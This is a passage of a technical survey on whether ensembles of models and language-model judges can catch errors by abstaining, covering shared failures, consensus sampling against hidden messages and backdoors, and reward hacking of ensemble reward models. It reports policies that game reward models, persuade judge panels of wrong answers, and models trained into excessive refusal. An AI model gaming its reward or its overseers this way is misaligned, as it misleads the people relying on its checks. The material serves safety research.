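| 0.317 (best fit) | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fitted visible share rises with model size throughout the plausible range of unavoidable loss, but at the bottom of that range it rises by only about one percentage point over a twentyfold increase in size. The trend reverses when the unavoidable loss is below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the model family, so the share would fall with size if text contained no randomness.

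Another reason to treat the estimate with care is that it extrapolates from the curves of existing models. Any error that doesn't shrink with model size therefore ends up in $E$ and counts as chance, including errors that every model makes because it lacks the right data. If there are such errors, the true $E$ is lower and the visible share smaller than estimated. The spread exponents are much more reliable because they don't depend on $E$.

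### Members that share their early training

Separate training runs are expensive, and a tempting economy is to train one model part of the way and then split it into several copies that finish with the data in different orders. The third law gives the price of doing this. If the members share the first $b$ units of a run of length $T$, the fraction of spread they lose is about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

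The spread between networks drops fastest with the first bit of shared training. Sharing the first tenth loses about 31 percent of the spread, sharing the first half loses twice that, and sharing nine-tenths loses 82 percent. For a pair of networks, sharing the first half saves only a quarter of the training compute.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) uses even less compute. It freezes a trained network and trains small additional matrices on top of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared it with ordinary training from the same checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the way through the run. Copies that continued training all their weights kept 25 to 38 percent of the spread of networks trained from separate seeds, while pairs of LoRA adapters kept 9 to 18 percent. Networks with larger adapters were more accurate, but even those with the largest adapters kept less than half the spread of copies that trained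 all their weights.

The law comes from byte-level models with at most 170 million parameters, with one parent model at each size. It also fails for members that share their whole training, predicting that they lose 86 percent of their spread when identical members have none. Still, members that share more of their training clearly disagree less. This is inconvenient because someone who has one very large model and wants an ensemble will be drawn to fine-tuning several copies of it, which removes the most disagreement of the methods tested.

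### Similar mistakes among capable models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about size in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 language models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

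Their measure extends error consistency, which treats two different wrong answers as a match. Imagine drawing one answer from each model at random, using the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two answers are the same, averaged over all questions. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and each question has $k$ options, then the agreement expected of unrelated models is

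$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

The similarity score is again $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$. With four options and two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would give a score of 0.25.

The score depends on confidence as well as similarity. If two identical models assign a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the three wrong answers on every question, their observed agreement is 0.52 and their score is zero. If two identical models are certain of every answer and right on 70 percent of questions, their score is one. Capable models might therefore score higher partly because they are more confident. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

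Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause either. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and changing the architecture may not be enough to eliminate it. All the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

When nine language models judged other models' written answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent. A consensus scheme that sends its hard cases to another language model instead of a person could therefore lose part of the benefit of abstaining.

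### Do the two results conflict?

Shared error can fall while mistakes become more alike. Suppose two small models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and so do two large ones:

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Questions both get wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Both wrong, if mistakes were independent | 16 | 1 |
| Share of a model's mistakes that the other doesn't repeat | 40% | 50% |
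| Similarity score | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the large models make fewer shared mistakes than the small ones, and that a larger share of each large model's mistakes shows up as disagreement. The similarity score still rises because it compares the overlap in mistakes with the overlap expected by chance, which is smaller for more accurate models. Assuming independent errors would underestimate the number of shared mistakes by a factor of 1.5 for the small models and 5 for the large ones.

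The two results are compatible, but they measure different things. One is the average loss in predicting the next piece of ordinary text, mostly among models that differ only in seed. The other concerns answers to test questions among models from different developers. Ordinary text contains many easy words, and a model can get much better at predicting those without becoming less likely to share a mistake on a hard question. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models more often choose the same wrong option, which suggests that this may happen.

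Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same models. The most useful experiment would be to train models from several seeds at each of several large sizes and count how often they all give the same wrong answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared seeds only up to 9.7 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest public models.

### Systematic and incoherent failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines whether advanced models fail systematically or at random. It splits each model's error into bias and variance and defines *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern.

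This variance isn't the variance of a deep ensemble. Hägele and colleagues never retrained a model. They asked one fixed model the same question at least 30 times, and the answers varied because language models choose their words partly at random. On the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt also varied. With squared error, a full account of a model's error would have three parts:

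$$\text{error}=\text{variance between samples}+\text{variance between seeds}+\text{shared error}.$$

The study measures the first part and counts the other two together as bias. If the first part were 0.15, the seeds' contribution 0.05 and the shared error 0.10, error-incoherence would be 50 percent. It would also be 50 percent if the seeds contributed nothing and the shared error were 0.15, even though a seed ensemble could then reveal no more than repeated sampling from one model.

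The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. It also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate. A second attempt therefore often wouldn't repeat a mistake made after long reasoning, which makes it easier to catch such mistakes by abstaining when attempts disagree.

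The effect of size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. This resembles the second scaling law, but the randomness again came from within a single model. In a survey, people judged more intelligent systems to be less coherent. Together these results give weak support for the paper's statement that larger systems are "often" more incoherent. Its abstract states more cautiously that the effect of scale depends on the experiment.

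Systematic errors can also be common when incoherence is high. Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise because bias has fallen or because variance has grown. Ding found consistent wrong answers on graduate-level science questions like those in this study.

Hägele and colleagues tried averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini as a remedy. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for a system acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

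They acknowledge limits to their conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They can measure bias only where the correct answer is known, which leaves out hidden or open-ended goals. They also believe that the training objectives for their tasks were sound. If an objective were wrong, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate the remaining error as models improve, because better training removes other errors but reproduces this one. Training with a new seed wouldn't remove it, since every ensemble member would train on the same objective.

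## What does shared failure do to abstention as a defence?

When shared failure makes all the members agree on a wrong answer, the system acts on it instead of abstaining. Adding members or tightening the threshold may make this mistake less common, but it also makes the system abstain on more cases that it would have got right.

### Risk and coverage

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers to describe an abstaining classifier. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those inputs. If we rank inputs from most to least trusted, we can choose any coverage by answering only the top of the ranking. The *risk–coverage curve* plots the risk at each coverage.

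*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives enough figures to trace one. An image classifier labelled 10,000 test images, ranked by the entropy of its predictions.

| Images answered | Errors among them | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 4,300 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 2,335 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% | 1,390 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% | 573 |
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% | 0 |

Abstaining on the 1,000 least trusted images avoids 427 errors but withholds 573 correct answers. Lowering coverage from 80 to 50 percent avoids only 90 more errors and withholds another 2,910 correct answers. Eight confident mistakes remain, which is too many if one of them could be irreversible.

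A designer can use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below a target with high probability, as long as future inputs come from the same source. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that agreement among models gives no such guarantee by itself.

The curve also depends on what we rank by. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who can check only a tenth of an ensemble's answers. Each simulated member's score is the sum of a signal pointing to the right answer, an ambiguity that all the members share, and the member's own noise. Ranking answers by disagreement lowered the share of errors caught by 13 to 65 percentage points compared with ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. The smallest gap, 13 points, occurred with three members, and in the same setting it grew to 57 points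 with fifty. Larger ensembles average away the members' own noise, so the remaining errors come mostly from the shared ambiguity, which causes no disagreement.

Entropy did well partly because the members' average prediction was near 50–50 for most of the simulated errors. It would miss an error that every member made confidently.

### The strictest form of consensus

El-Yaniv and Wiener also describe a method of abstaining that prevents all errors. The classifier answers a new input only if all the hypotheses in a given class that label every training example correctly also agree on the new input's label. If the true rule is in the class, the answer is always right, and no other error-free method has higher coverage. For a finite class, the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. For an infinite class, any error-free method may have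 to reject every input, as in a case El-Yaniv and Wiener describe for linear classifiers.

We can sometimes apply this rule without listing the hypotheses. For linear classifiers, we can add the new input to the training data with one label, then with the other. If some linear classifier fits the data each time, the hypotheses conflict and the method abstains.

This test would abstain on nearly every new input if applied to a large neural network, because such a network can fit almost any labels (Hacohen and colleagues' networks memorised a whole set of shuffled ones). An ensemble answers far more often because it compares only the few hypotheses that training happens to find, but it loses the guarantee, and errors get through wherever those hypotheses agree on a wrong answer.

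### Independent training and independent failure

How often that happens depends on how difficulty varies between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for *N-version programming*, in which several programmers separately write their own versions of a program and the system compares the outputs. Their model assumes that the versions are independent random draws from a population. This assumption is debatable for programmers but fits networks trained from new random seeds very well.

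Let θ(x) be the share of all possible training runs that would get input *x* wrong, and draw *M* members at random. On that one input the members' failures are independent, so all *M* are wrong with probability $\theta(x)^M$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{all } M \text{ wrong})=E\big[\theta(x)^M\big]\;\ge\;\big(E[\theta(x)]\big)^M.$$

The right side is a member's average error rate raised to the power *M*, which is the estimate we would get by assuming independence. For two members, the difference between the sides is the variance of θ. For more members, the inequality still holds because powers give extra weight to the largest values of θ. In both cases, the sides are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

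Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time rather than 25, even though neither coin affects the other.

The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Take five members that are each wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on 1 question in 100,000. Now suppose that θ is 0.8 on a tenth of the questions and about 0.022 on the rest. Each member is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the chance that all five are wrong is

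$$0.1\times0.8^5+0.9\times0.022^5\approx 3.3\%,$$

which is over 3,000 times higher. (With more than two possible answers, this is only an upper limit on undetected errors.)

### Why more members may not help

In that example, adding members would eventually solve the problem, because one training run in five answers even a hard question correctly. Suppose instead that every run fails on the same 3 percent of questions, and θ is about 0.072 on the rest. The average error rate is again 10 percent. The table compares the two cases for an ensemble that answers only when it is unanimous.

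| Members | Hard questions (θ = 0.8): all wrong | Coverage | Risk | Impossible questions (θ = 1): all wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 93% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 87% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 84% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 70% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 73% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 49% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 58% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 25% | 12% |

As in Chen's model of joint failure, adding members can't reduce the rate of unanimous errors below the share of questions on which every run fails. In the second case, the risk on answered questions triples between 2 and 20 members. Each new member disagrees with some correct answers, so the ensemble abstains on more questions it would have got right. The members still agree on the questions that every run gets wrong, and these make up a growing share of what the ensemble answers. The number of wrong actions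 hardly changes, but the human gets many more queries and has less reason to trust the remaining answers.

McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs seem closer to the second case, because all 100 failed on the same 5 percent of familiar sentences.

A stricter threshold can't help either, because unanimous answers already have the lowest possible disagreement, and a threshold that rejected them would reject everything. In the five-member version of the second case, 70 percent of questions get unanimous answers. Disagreement can't rank these questions against one another, so the risk–coverage curve is flat below 70 percent coverage.

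Unanimity has an advantage over majority voting. With five members and θ at 0.8, the majority is wrong 94 percent of the time, but all five are wrong only 33 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee mostly studied majority voting, where adding versions makes failure more likely on any input with θ above one half. In one of their examples, seven versions failed less often than any larger number.

### Twenty-seven programs

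*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and checked the outputs against a thoroughly tested reference program.

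Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings that several programmers had independently. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones.

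The result is evidence against assuming that versions fail independently, but not against redundancy. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another randomly chosen version failed on the same test only about 2 percent of the time. One unreliable version, which mostly failed alone, caused half of all failures, and without it the figure could be as high as 4 percent. Comparing two versions would therefore have caught nearly all failures. Networks that differ only in seed share far more of their mistakes. In the experiments by McCoy and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues, a second network repeated at least 30 percent of the first one's mistakes, with the same wrong label.

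Engineers were already using agreement between programs as a safety check. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, which runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ by too much, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Each system had a safe fallback, but would still have acted on an error that its two programs shared.

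Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that joint failures occur less than once in a billion inputs, we would need about three billion tests with no joint failures. An AI developer relying on unanimity to prevent rare disasters would face the same difficulty.

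### How many votes is an ensemble worth?

Researchers often summarise shared error as an *effective number of voters*. Suppose *M* members have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\bigl(1+(M-1)r\bigr).$$

With *n* independent members it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

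However many members we add, this number never exceeds $1/r$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled the same pairs, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6.

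*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differ only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At those correlations, an unlimited number of judges differing only in seed would be worth fewer than three independent judges, and an unlimited number of different models would be worth about four.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also concludes that a unanimous verdict from ten judges contains only 3.51 judges' worth of evidence. That doesn't follow from the correlation, because the formula describes how much an average varies. The evidence from unanimity depends on how often every member fails at once, and Chen showed that pairwise correlations don't determine this. The two cases in the earlier table show how misleading the effective number can be. Here the estimate treats the ensemble as *n* independent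 members, each wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Case | Members | Correlation | Effective number | Estimated rate of all wrong | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Hard questions | 20 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Impossible questions | 5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Impossible questions | 20 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 0.07% | 3.0% |

The estimate is about 20 times too high in one case and about 45 times too low in another. At 20 members, the ensemble with the lower correlation is more dangerous, even though it is supposedly worth twice as many votes.

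Kohli also counted joint failures, which is more useful for abstention. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02 percent expected under independence. Unanimity was still informative, since a majority vote on all 1,000 pairs was wrong 28 percent of the time. A user who abstained whenever the judges disagreed would cut the error rate by about two-thirds but would abstain on 68 percent of pairs. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, although the correlation remained high on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

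### Consensus sampling with a hidden message

The case for abstention is strongest when enough models are safe. In Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, for example, *s* of the *k* models are safe and the algorithm abstains after rejecting *R* candidates.

Kalai and colleagues tested it on images with hidden messages. Two sources generated ordinary pictures with the image model Janus-Pro-7B. The third used the same model but secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. People can't see the difference, but it can be detected from the probabilities, because the third source assigns its own picture a probability of one and the ordinary sources assign it a probability close to zero.

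With *k* at 3 and *s* at 2, one round goes like this:

1. Pick a source at random and draw a picture from it.
2. If the picture is ordinary, the two ordinary sources give it the same probability *p* and the third gives it zero. The average of the two lowest probabilities is *p*/2 and the average of all three is 2*p*/3, so the algorithm accepts the picture with probability 3/4.
3. If the picture carries the message, its two lowest probabilities are almost zero, so the algorithm almost certainly rejects it.

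Each round therefore produces a picture about half the time, so the chance of abstaining halves with every extra round. In 30 trials, the algorithm abstained 37 percent of the time with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and never with four. It never returned a picture with a hidden message, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 12 percent. Picking a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time.

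This was an easy test because the two safe sources were the same model. Kalai and colleagues define the *overlap* of the safe models as the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them gives that output. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35 percent for ten rounds and 12 percent for twenty. But with twenty rounds, the risk can be up to twenty times the safe models' average. Overlap is likely to be larger for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers than for long passages of free text.

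Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a later variant that, after the last rejection, returns one of the rejected candidates with probability one half. This halves the rate of abstention, but Kalai and colleagues' result implies that it must also reduce worst-case protection.

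For a seed ensemble, the doubtful assumption is that at least *s* members are safe on each prompt. Suppose *s* is 3 and there are five members, each unsafe on 10 percent of prompts. If their failures were independent, fewer than three would be safe on about 0.9 percent of prompts. If θ is 0.8 on a tenth of prompts, as in the earlier example, that rises to 9.4 percent. With *s* at 1, the assumption fails only when no member is safe, which happens on 3.3 percent of prompts, but a single bad member can then force the system to abstain every time.

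Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against *backdoors* (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many models. An ensemble trained on a single dataset loses much of this advantage if the backdoor is in the data.

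### Caution from an ensemble

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best results for ordinary seed ensembles. The agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always earns 0.25. Nobody tells the agent that this action is special.

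The agent learns as follows:

1. Train 2,000 networks from different seeds to predict the reward for each action.
2. Draw 20 of them at random and find the one that predicts the least reward for the agent's current policy.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more according to that network, then repeat with 20 others, for 100 rounds.

All the networks learn that asking for help earns 0.25. Suppose the agent then sees a picture of a boot, and a fraction *q* of the networks predict a reward of 1 for answering "7" while the rest predict 0. The expected worst prediction among 20 networks is $q^{20}$, so always answering "7" beats asking for help only if *q* is above 93 percent.

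When the cautious agent considered each image separately, it asked for help on 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters. An agent relying on a single network asked on less than 2 percent of either. The cautious agent asked on less than 2 percent of familiar digits, so it rarely abstained needlessly.

The system was much less cautious when it had to find one policy for all the clothing images together, and it asked for help on only 29 percent of them. The worst network was then the one with the lowest average over the whole set, so its uncertainty about a single boot could be averaged out. A consensus scheme should therefore check for disagreement on each input separately.

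The agent mostly failed to ask for help on letters that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. The networks agree on these unfamiliar inputs, so training more networks would help little. The agent also needed enough data to learn that asking for help always brings a reward. With 1 percent of the training images, it showed no extra caution.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then tried a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and in the test they also appeared on it. The agents knew exactly how the car would move and were uncertain only about rewards, which made the problem much easier than real driving. Ordinary agents kept driving at nearly full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. The cautious agents slowed down because some of their networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on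 it. If every seed had produced a network that treated obstacles on the road as harmless, the agents would not have slowed down, even with 2,000 networks.

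## What happens when an optimiser looks for inputs on which the members agree?

The cautious driving agents searched for behaviour that their networks scored highly. Even if the networks rarely share an error, a search like this can make shared errors frequent.

Suppose every member of an ensemble overrates the same one in 10,000 of a language model's answers, and gives all the other answers a similar, lower score. For an answer picked at random, the chance of joint failure is 0.01 percent. Now let the system write $n$ answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-n*. An overrated answer wins whenever one turns up, which happens with probability

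$$1-(1-0.0001)^n.$$

The risk of a joint failure is 1 percent with 100 answers and 71 percent with 12,500. Eckhardt and Lee's joint-failure formula averages over inputs as they arrive, so it understates the risk when a system picks inputs by their scores.

Training can have the same effect. The usual objective is the average score minus a *drift penalty*, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the overrated answers score one point more than the rest and λ is 0.1, their probability relative to the rest grows by a factor of about 22,000, and their share rises from 0.01 percent to 69 percent. With λ at 0.2, it rises only to 1.5 percent. *Theoretical Limits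 of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the flaw and with 1/λ.

### Reward models and three ways to combine them

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score new answers, and the language model is then trained to get high scores. In *reward hacking*, the language model exploits errors in the reward model, so its scores rise while its answers stop improving or get worse.

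An obvious defence is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. The designer can use the members' mean score, their minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

$$-\beta\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s e^{-r_s/\beta}\Bigr),$$

where $r_s$ is member $s$'s score. A very large β gives the mean, a β near zero gives the minimum, and values in between give roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If all the members give the same score, the formula returns that score whatever β is.

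| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, one member overrates it | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Bad, all members overrate it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The two cautious rules reject the answer that only one member overrates, but they still give the top rank to the answer that every member overrates.

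### The 2023 experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that caution worked very well. Instead of paying for human judgements, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training comparisons, and later treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed of their final training. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

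With best-of-n, for $n$ up to 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty completely prevented reward hacking, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Final quality was about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

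This test was favourable to ensembles. The stand-in defined quality, so the experiment couldn't detect an error that the stand-in shared with the members. The labels were also flipped at random, so the flips contained no pattern for all the members to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all about equally accurate on familiar data.

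In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its choice. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored it much lower than those from the same run did. Optimising against one member therefore creates disagreement with the others, but less of it is visible when the members share a pretraining run, as their smaller spread would suggest.

The ensembles showed the same pattern. On a Reddit summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the original language model. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3 percent with an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 percent with an ensemble of five that differed in pretraining. An independent language-model judge also favoured the ensembles, but detected more reward hacking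 than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained models' outputs. About 8 percent of the chatbot answers in the human comparisons were lists, but roughly half of the model's answers were lists after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. This makes mistakes less likely but the summary less useful. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not prevent any of these changes.

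People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so the members all learned that longer was better. The comparisons contained few summaries long enough to show where this stops being true. Training pushed the language model's summaries to those lengths, where the members all extrapolated in the same wrong way.

These tests used the mean score, so a stricter rule might have stopped some of the changes. For example, when each member was used alone, the rise in lists reached 50 percent with only three of the five. But summary length changed with every member, and taking the minimum score generally did worse than the other rules in the study's best-of-n tests.

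### More scorers against more search

Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since studied ensembles of $n$ reward models drawn at random from one training procedure. They proved that, as $n$ grows, a language model trained as well as possible against the ensemble's average score approaches the true quality of one trained against the average reward of all possible runs. The difference in quality shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If most runs produce a reward model that scores long summaries too highly, even an unlimited ensemble will do the same.

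Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the damage from a search of a given size. Let $v$ be the variance of the ensemble's average error. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the winner of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question. The table gives this limit when each scorer's error has variance 1 and each pair has correlation 0.5.

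| Scorers | $v$ | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The limit for an unlimited number of scorers choosing among 10,000 answers is the same as for one scorer choosing among 100. The limit depends only on the variance of the average, so the effective number of voters is a suitable summary here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 as judges, about the same as among Google's Gemini models. Six such judges were worth 1.88 independent ones, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. If the judges' scores followed the same pattern, adding those five would lower the limit by about 30 percent.

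Disagreement does not reveal this growing error. If the members' errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations, and are unrelated to answer quality, an answer's average score is statistically independent of how much the members disagree about it. On average, the members therefore disagree no more about the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers than about a random one. If the selection rule also penalises disagreement, they disagree less about the selected answer.

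Afrin and Shihab's own test used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by mean score gave a correct answer on 10 percent of problems, although one was available on about 37 percent. Using all five judges was 2.8 percentage points better than using one, but neither selecting by minimum score nor penalising uncertainty was clearly better than using the mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, so these results are little evidence about stronger ones.

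### Training against a unanimous panel

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the strictest rule. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, and Zhou kept it from reasoning step by step so that it would make many mistakes. Three language models from different companies judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and training rewarded an answer only if all three accepted it. Before training, the panel accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers. Afterwards it accepted 73 percent, and the Qwen model was no more accurate. A larger judge that played no part in the training accepted 56 percent of the wrong answers before it and 85 percent after.

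In another run, the model trained only against its own verdicts, and Zhou showed the results to the same kind of panel.

| | All three accept a wrong answer | Expected if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 24% |
| After training | 55% | 47% |

(We calculated the last column from each judge's acceptance rate.) Training made unanimous mistakes more common because it raised every judge's error rate, even though the judges' mistakes overlapped less, relative to chance, than before. A designer who tracked only the correlation between the judges could have concluded that the panel was becoming safer.

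Zhou found that a judge accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own solution before comparing it with the model's, compared with 72 percent when it was merely told to check the answer by recomputing it. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The method therefore needs a judge that can solve the problem, and it made the weakest judge in a programming test less reliable.

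A shared error can also cause too much abstention. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about these capitals. On questions not used in training, the two trained models then declined to name 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they had known.

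The trained models also refused more than their judges did. After training with single judges, the Llama model refused 62 to 95 percent of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Errors about individual answers mostly did not spread to other questions, but training amplified the judges' doubts about a whole category, the kind of error that judges are most likely to share.

Even strong judges can share a flaw in their instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. When the scoring guide omitted important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

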